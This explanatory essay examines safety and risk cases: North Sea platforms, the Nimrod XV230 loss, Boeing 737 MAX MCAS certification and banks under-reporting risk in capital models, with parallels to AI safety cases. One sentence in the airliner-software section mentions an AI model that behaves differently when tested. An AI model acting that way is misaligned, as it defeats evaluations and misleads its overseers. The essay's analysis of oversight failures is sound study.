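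One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to modify or replace a riser, the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to workers on board were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

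But only about 10 per cent of the sampled notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management. The others led to clarifications or more information, which means that much of the assessors' effort improved documents rather than platforms. HSE argued that operators had made other improvements in advance because they knew assessors would probe their work. This is plausible, but HSE could not measure the effect. One manager told researchers that the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles".

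Many of the people the safety cases were meant to protect also had little connection to them. Operators often hired contractors for the quantified risk analysis, and more than a fifth of workers surveyed believed that HSE wrote the safety cases. The regulator also faced pressure from industry. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson accused companies of using their negotiations with the regulator to block stricter rules.

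### Whether the offshore regime reduced risk

The operators' estimates for the 13 installations implied a total of four deaths a year before the repairs and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. Both totals are predictions, and HSE warned that commercial changes and other safety work had probably contributed to the fall.

HSE thought comparing before and after was sensible because many of the uncertainties would cancel out, as they do when engineers compare two reactors. The estimated totals look too high, though. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if the whole industry had been as dangerous as estimated for them, about 50 people would have died each year. That equals a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every three or four years, but British waters had seen only one in more than two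 decades of production.

The sample may have been unusually dangerous, but part of the excess could come from HSE's arithmetic. If the individual risk is for someone who is always on board, counting both crews doubles the estimated number of deaths. This error would double both totals and leave the 70 per cent unchanged. The percentage would be wrong, however, if operators overestimated only the initial risk or were too optimistic about the repairs.

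It is also hard to say how much of any improvement came from the safety cases. Companies spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on them by the end of 1995, but they were already making other changes in response to the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports, for example, that they fitted 57 more underwater isolation systems at a cost of over £250 million. Nine of the 21 companies in HSE's management survey said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Because every existing installation had the same deadline, researchers had no comparison group without safety cases.

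No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation has since caused deaths on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that the new regulations reduced the risk. Britain had one such disaster in the 26 years between its first offshore gas in 1967 and the regulations in 1993. At the same rate, the chance of having none in the next 33 years would still have been more than one in four.

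Oil and gas leaks are more useful for this purpose because they are common enough to count. Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, reported that major and significant leaks rose from 61 to 85 in a year, according to figures HSE published in December 2010. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one year in 20. The head of HSE's offshore division called the number a key indicator of how well the industry was managing its major accident risks. Around the thirtieth anniversary of the Piper Alpha disaster, HSE warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster", according to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. A safety case that HSE accepted years earlier can't show whether the leak rate is rising, so HSE needs leak counts as well as safety cases.

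### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct in the fuselage. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the danger to poor design and modifications since the 1960s, which let fuel touch pipes at 400 degrees. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

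BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case for the MOD's Nimrod project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" in the finished safety case. Hazard H73, a fire around the hot-air duct, was in both groups.

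At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the MOD also accepted the safety case with little challenge. A reader needed no specialist knowledge of fuel systems to see that H73 was still open. Under HSE's offshore procedure, an operator had to resolve any issue serious enough to rule out acceptance before HSE would accept its safety case. No outside body had that power over the MOD's project team.

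Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* attributes the lack of interest partly to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Suppose 30 aircraft had flown for 30 years without a fire of this kind. By the rule used for the gas tanks, those 900 aircraft-years would exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one fire per 300 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 30 would lose an aircraft every ten years on average.

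The Nimrod's history was also a poor guide to its current risk, although the safety case started from the assumption that age was evidence of safety. The RAF had been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and they became harder to maintain as they aged. Earlier fuel leaks had caused little alarm. Offshore operators also had to write safety cases for structures that had been in use for decades, but they found most of the scope for reducing risk on their oldest platforms.

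The MOD was also under financial pressure. A 1998 report had warned of staff shortages and declining experience among those who kept the Nimrod flying, and the MOD's logistics organisation then had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*. In these circumstances, the people who approved the safety case, which was nominally an argument about risk, used it as evidence that the project team had met the requirement to have one.

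### From safety cases to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that the job was to manage risk, not assume safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority began work in April 2010 as a new regulator for military flying. It is part of the MOD but separate from the teams that run the aircraft.

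Calling the document a risk case would probably have made little difference by itself, since BAE Systems could still have left H73 open. Having the operator's own staff write it is a bigger change, because they know how people fly and repair the aircraft in practice. The separate regulator most directly addresses what went wrong at the handover.

An influential paper on AI suggested reviewing a risk case alongside a developer's safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that Haddon-Cave intended risk cases to replace safety cases, not to supplement them. They also criticise many proposed AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because the developer's tests before release found no problems, with little explanation of how its design and training reduced the hazards. The Nimrod's supporters made a similar mistake when they treated the absence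 of accidents as an argument for safety.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem extends beyond one badly made document. She advised the American commission on the 2010 oil blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins reports in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Leveson examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and opposed adopting it in the United States. She later summarised her reasons on an engineers' mailing list, in a discussion titled *NYTimes* (2014).

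Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. An engineer asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, and a persuasive argument may bias the reviewer too. Leveson prefers rules that prescribe the analysis, because an engineer who has to follow a set procedure does not choose which evidence to give the regulator. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

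She also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might make. A European regulator told her that he relied on companies' probabilistic risk assessments because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how he could then tell whether the assessments were right, he had no answer. Staffing also differed widely between countries. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58.

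Her last objection is that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. She points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, uses prescriptive regulation.

### How far the replies succeed

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why Britain and Australia insist on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He considers the Nimrod a seriously flawed model of a safety case regime and objects to its prominence in Leveson's paper. HSE's 588 notes support him to some extent, but his reply makes Leveson's point about staffing more important, because a regulator with one inspector for 58 installations could not challenge safety cases in the same way.

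Wilkinson is more convincing on prescriptive rules. They also rest on an argument, that anyone who follows them will be safe, and it needs as much evidence as any other. A fixed procedure stops operators from choosing their own evidence, but the people who write it must decide which hazards it covers, and they can choose badly, as they did with the early American reactor rules. Wilkinson adds that the American nuclear submarines Leveson cites, which have an excellent record without safety cases, have a few similar designs and one owner. North Sea platforms vary far more, which makes detailed rules harder to write.

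The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to make people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats the criticisms from Haddon-Cave and Leveson as problems that better practice must solve. In one method, eliminative argumentation, engineers list the doubts about each claim and try to eliminate them with evidence. For the claim that fuel cannot reach the Nimrod's hot-air duct, they would ask whether a coupling might leak, whether fuel might overflow during refuelling, and whether the duct's insulation might have gaps. If the evidence eliminated only two of these doubts, they would report two out of three and show which one remained.

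Listing defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) changes the author's task from collecting support to looking for problems, which answers much of Leveson's objection. But the score is only as reliable as the list, and an author who thinks the aircraft is safe may list few defeaters, so it helps if outsiders add their own. The open hazards in the Nimrod safety case were close to a list of defeaters, and the MOD accepted the case anyway. Looking for defeaters does little good unless someone has the authority to withhold approval while serious ones remain.

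Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and strongly support them, accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. They reject some other criticisms, which they say rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development.

The replies are weakest on the complaint about evidence. Wilkinson agrees that there have been few rigorous studies. He quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, no one had examined the operations so systematically before. This is evidence that safety cases changed how people worked, but not that they prevented accidents.

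Wilkinson also shows that Leveson's evidence is thin. Her 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but gave no source. The official offshore figures he cites start in the late 1990s, after the regime began, so they cannot show whether it made the industry safer or less safe. In the 2014 discussion, Leveson called it "dicey at best" to attribute differences in national accident rates to the type of regulation. The same caution applies to comparing civil aviation with oil platforms, because they differ in far more than whether they use safety cases.

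## Airliner software and the Boeing 737 MAX: numbers that testing cannot reach

Nancy Leveson pointed to civil aviation as an industry with an excellent safety record and prescriptive rules. One of those rules, however, is about risk. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its current advice on how to do this in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

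| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About one in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About one in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few passengers badly hurt or killed | About one in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion |

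The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They wanted Concorde to do better than that. Adding up the rates of every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such failures and allowed each an equal share of the target, one per billion hours.

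A limit of one in a billion per flight hour is less extreme than it sounds. An aircraft that flew continuously at that limit would have about a 9 in a million chance of the failure each year, close to the limit for the chlorine tank. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a given catastrophic failure. If there were 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, each at its limit, the fleet could expect ten accidents.

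The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate goals, and meeting one is not enough to comply. No single failure may be capable of causing a catastrophe, however unlikely. The maker must also deal with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a backup has silently failed on one flight in 1,000, the part it protects must not fail more than once in a million hours. Until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the rule, American regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe.

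For hardware, engineers reach these figures with fault trees, as they do for reactors. If each of two computers breaks down once in 50,000 hours, the chance that both break down in the same hour is 0.4 in a billion, provided the breakdowns are independent. But if both computers run the same program, a mistake in it can disable both at once, so the maker needs to know how often the program fails.

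### How long a test would take

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Before accepting a long clean run as evidence that the rate is below λ, a tester wants that chance to be small, since otherwise a worse program could easily have passed by luck. If α is the doubt the tester will accept, e^(−λt) must be no more than α, which gives:

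t = −ln(α) ÷ λ

At 99 per cent confidence α is 0.01, and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. For a rate of one in a billion, the test must therefore last 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure. (At 95 per cent the figure is about 3, the number used earlier for the gas tanks.) Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need more than 50 years. Testing can demonstrate the limit for a major failure, because ten test rigs could complete the required 460,000 hours in about five years.

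Littlewood and Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, reached a similar answer by another route. They concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run without failure for a given time, should believe it has an even chance of running that long again without failure. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program even odds of completing another billion.

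The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the program afterwards. For an aircraft, the test inputs have to occur about as often as they would in service, including combinations of bad weather and broken sensors that the tester may not have thought of. The formula also applies to miles driven by a driverless car, but it does not hold for an AI model that behaves differently when tested.

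### Three ways round the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined the main shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate. They tried this on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent after six fixes. It would need 23 fixes to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But the bugs that are easiest to find are fixed first, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

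Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

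Better programmers might avoid shared mistakes, but nobody could confirm that they had. Butler and Finelli imagined software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

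The third shortcut was to rely on a good development process. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has produced an ultra-reliable program in all n attempts. Someone with no prior opinion about the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the next program will not be ultra-reliable. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike and that someone knows the earlier programs were ultra-reliable.

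Both pairs concluded that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software before it entered service. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some products are very reliable, but people learn which ones from years of use. They suggested designing systems to depend less on software, and cited British nuclear guidance under which nobody could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety software. An operator who needed a lower figure had to add separate protection.

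### A development level instead of a failure rate

Aviation kept the one-in-a-billion limit but did not require developers to show that their software met it. The industry standard, now called DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E based on the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives; Level C, for major failures, has 62; and Level E has none. The objectives cover, for example, whether each requirement has corresponding code, whether each piece of code has a corresponding requirement, and who checked the work.

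At Level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a function might lower the nose if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time. They would reveal a missing check on the flaps, but not that the sensor was wrong or that lowering the nose at that moment would crash the aircraft.

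A Level A certificate therefore demonstrates compliance. It gives a reviewer good reason to think that the code does what its requirements specify, but it doesn't establish a failure rate and contains little evidence that the requirements themselves are safe. In Littlewood and Strigini's critical summary of the policy, regulators require a very low probability of failure, cannot prove it, and so accept "some other, insufficient method of certification".

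Supporters can point to good results. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it considers that the safety achieved in service with these methods has remained acceptable. This is evidence about the whole system of design rules, testing, pilots and maintenance, so it can't show how much the software levels contribute. A good average also doesn't guarantee that the next design, with a new kind of function, is comparable to earlier ones.

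Some engineers also defended the policy by arguing that testing was infeasible, a use of the argument that the policy's critics had not intended. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the industry had collected little evidence on whether its recommended practices worked. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the results depended on whether the simulator was right. Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to state their confidence in each claim, and warned against a retreat into "compliance-based schemes" that gave nobody a reason to learn.

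### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

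On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. On both flights the software did what its requirements specified.

Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing designed the MAX, advised that a single failure should not prevent a safe landing or significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. By Boeing's reasoning, MCAS met this guidance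 because the crew would cope with an unwanted activation.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and start correcting it within about four seconds. America's National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. In the accidents, the same bad reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

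Boeing had some warning. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. These concerns were defeaters in the safety-case sense, and both were correct.

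MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it worked only at high speed, needed a second signal that the aircraft was in a hard manoeuvre, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers kept the classification, on the grounds that the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. But MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it, so several activations could move the stabiliser through most of its range.

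### What the numbers would have shown

Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them in March 2019. They had been delivered gradually, and at about 3,000 hours a year each, the fleet had flown roughly a million hours. A false reading had triggered MCAS on three known flights, two of which crashed. On the third, the flight before the Lion Air accident, the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed. Three such failures in a million hours is within the limit of ten for a major failure, but two crashes is about 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The failure rate therefore roughly met Boeing's target, but Boeing should have set the target for a catastrophic failure.

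Estimating the probability that pilots would fail to control MCAS could have exposed the problem. Rasmussen's reactor study put the chance of an operator making some simple mistakes at one in 100. If one crew in 100 had failed to control MCAS, three activations per million hours would have meant 30 crashes per billion hours, 30 times the limit. Even in its current guidance, the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate probabilities for crew errors. If specialists agree that pilots would recognise the problem and have time to act, the analyst may assume that they do, which in effect sets the chance of error to zero.

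After the first crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. According to the House committee, an internal analysis in December 2018 predicted about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that is about 35 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The agency had already reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came three months after the analysis. A risk estimate is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what level of risk would ground the aircraft.

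### Who checked Boeing's work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has authorised company employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, according to the House committee.

In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents and never presented the function as a whole. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 expansion of MCAS but key certification engineers did not.

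Delegation is only part of the explanation. An FAA engineer with the same scattered documents and the same assumption about pilots might also have approved MCAS, and some of the agency's staff had the missing information. But delegation made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would question the classification, and the insiders best placed to question it worked for a company that wanted to deliver the aircraft on time. Indonesia's investigators also blamed faulty repair and maintenance of the sensor, which explains the wrong reading on that aircraft but not why one wrong reading could bring it down.

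The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had changed MCAS in three ways, none of which required a better estimate of how often software fails. The revised MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once for each high reading, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the column.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Aircraft makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each of their employees who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour that the design relies on.

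An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced but not removed the scope for retaliation, particularly over pay and layoffs. In its guidance that August, the FAA carried out another of the Act's instructions by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and how quickly pilots would respond to them. The classification still depends on specialists' judgement of what a crew will do, but for critical features the regulator itself now has to examine that judgement.

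## Bank capital models: risk estimates supplied by the regulated firm

A large bank estimates how much its trading desks could lose and how many of its borrowers will default, and its regulator uses these estimates to set the bank's minimum capital. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banks find capital expensive to raise, so they gain by reporting less risk, much as an AI developer may gain by rating a new model as low-risk.

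A bank learns how good its risk estimates are sooner than a reactor's owner does, because trading desks make or lose money every day and some companies default every year. Researchers can therefore compare the estimates with the results. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI developers should also model their own risks, with independent experts auditing the work and regulators comparing the results with set limits. Banking offers unusually good evidence of how firms behave under such an arrangement.

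### Value at risk and the backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 per cent is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. The bank's model calculates VaR from how much prices have moved and how closely they have moved together.

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models for trading risk. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR. Banks typically calculated ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by √10 (about 3.16), so a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million needed at least $10 million × 3.16 × 3, or about $95 million.

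The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a test to discourage low estimates. Every quarter, the bank counts how many times its daily loss exceeded its VaR in the past year, or about 250 trading days. A sound model should produce 2.5 of these breaches on average. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at three. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is four.

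The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone:

| Days on which losses stay within VaR | Average breaches a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model almost never falls in the red zone, but a model with three times too many breaches avoids it in 78 per cent of years, and one with five times too many avoids it in about one year in five. If supervisors raised the multiplier automatically at five breaches, they would catch most of the bad models but also penalise about one sound bank in nine each year. As a compromise, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier in the yellow zone, but the bank can avoid the increase by showing that its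 model is sound and the breaches were bad luck.

These percentages apply only if one day's breach does not make another more likely. In a crisis, prices can swing more widely for weeks, and a model based on calmer months may fail repeatedly for a single reason. The Committee allowed supervisors to make an exception for such a sudden change, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

### What a bank gains by reporting too little

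Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, but it reports a figure that covers only 97 per cent of days. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, the reported VaR will be about $8.1 million, because the 97 per cent point lies 1.88 standard deviations from the average and the 99 per cent point lies 2.33. With VaR scaled to ten days and a multiplier of three, the bank needs $77 million of capital instead of $95 million.

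Breaches will then push the multiplier up. Its probability-weighted average is about 3.63, which brings the average requirement to $93 million. An honest bank also has some breaches by chance, so its average multiplier is 3.05 and its average requirement is $96 million. The penalty therefore cancels most of the saving from under-reporting, but still leaves the under-reporting bank with a lower average requirement than the honest one. The Committee had chosen the increases to bring a weak model back to the 99 per cent standard, not to punish the bank. The bank also gets the saving before any penalty, which matters most if it is short of capital now. The possibility that the supervisor may investigate, or withdraw permission to use the model, is a stronger deterrent.

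### Trading risk, 2002 to 2013

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks understated their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and breaches from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in 100. A rise in breaches therefore means that the estimates were too low, regardless of how much risk the bank took.

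A sound model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks' overall average was close to this, at 0.54, but they averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Their models overestimated risk in calm years and greatly underestimated it during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed accurate estimates.

Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, even after they allowed for each bank's usual record and for conditions in each quarter. Surprise at the size of the crisis could explain a rise in breaches across all banks, but would not by itself explain this link with equity. They also found that VaR responded less to past market swings at banks with little equity, which suggests that these banks used their freedom to choose lower volatility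 figures. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, likewise found that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods.

The banks losing capital may simply have had the worst models. To separate bad modelling from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces extra scrutiny and has less to lose from a sixth. Banks just above the border had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, and it is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply there. However, breaches tend to cluster in turbulent markets, and a sample of 16 banks probably contains few quarters near the border, so this evidence is only suggestive.

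### German loans, 2008 to 2012

Lending provides a better comparison because some estimates affected how much capital a bank needed and others did not. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own estimate of the probability that a company would default within a year to calculate the capital it needed for a loan. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of €100 to a company without a credit rating needed €8 of capital, whatever the company's risk.

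Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, out of 1,603 in their data. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans where its estimate determined the capital required and others where it reported an estimate that did not affect the capital required. The data came from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

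| Loans | Estimated defaults per year | Actual defaults per year | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

A recession alone would not explain why the estimates that determined capital were too low, because the same banks slightly overestimated defaults where their estimates did not determine capital. Differences between the two groups of borrowers do not fully explain the gap either. When Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year, those that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

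The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital is most sensitive to the estimated default rate when that rate is low, so a small cut in the estimate for a safe borrower produces a large saving. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06 per cent and the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent, about nine times the estimate. For an unsecured €100 loan, the estimates implied €1.90 of capital and the actual default rate implied €6.10. Across all the loans whose estimates determined capital, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

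The low estimates left the banks with less capital than the regulators intended, whatever the cause. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. When several banks assess the same company, the one with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the estimates attached to new loans will be too low on average even if every bank is honest. The data partly fit this explanation, because the errors were larger on loans made after the rules changed, and banks did not cut their estimates when existing loans moved to the new approach. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults, since Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

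The supervisors had approved these models and checked them one at a time. Suppose a portfolio has 100 corporate loans with an estimated default rate of 0.06 per cent and a true rate of 0.53 per cent. If defaults are independent, there will be none in nearly six years out of ten, which would seem to confirm the estimate. In a pool of 10,000 such loans, about 53 would default in a year instead of the expected six. Behn and colleagues could see the bias because they pooled the records of many banks. They also had data on interest rates, which the supervisors lacked.

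### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Under the output floor in the final Basel III package of 2017, such a bank's requirement cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the amount calculated under a revised standard approach. Nuclear regulators keep fixed requirements alongside calculated risk for a similar reason.

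At the old flat rate of €8 per €100, the floor would be €5.80. That is three times the €1.90 implied by banks' estimates for the German loans they rated safest, and close to the €6.10 implied by those loans' actual defaults. The comparison is rough because the floor applies to a bank's total requirement and the revised standard approach distinguishes more finely between borrowers.

The floor limits how far a low risk estimate can reduce a bank's capital requirement, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A bank whose requirement is above the floor can still lower it by understating its risks. At the floor, a bank with safe loans gets no further reduction for them, so it has some reason to switch to riskier loans that pay more interest. Critics made the same complaint about the simple categories in the first Basel agreement, a problem Basel II was meant to fix. *Basel III output floor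 set to bind 24% of banks*, a Risk.net report on the Committee's figures, projects that the floor will determine the requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

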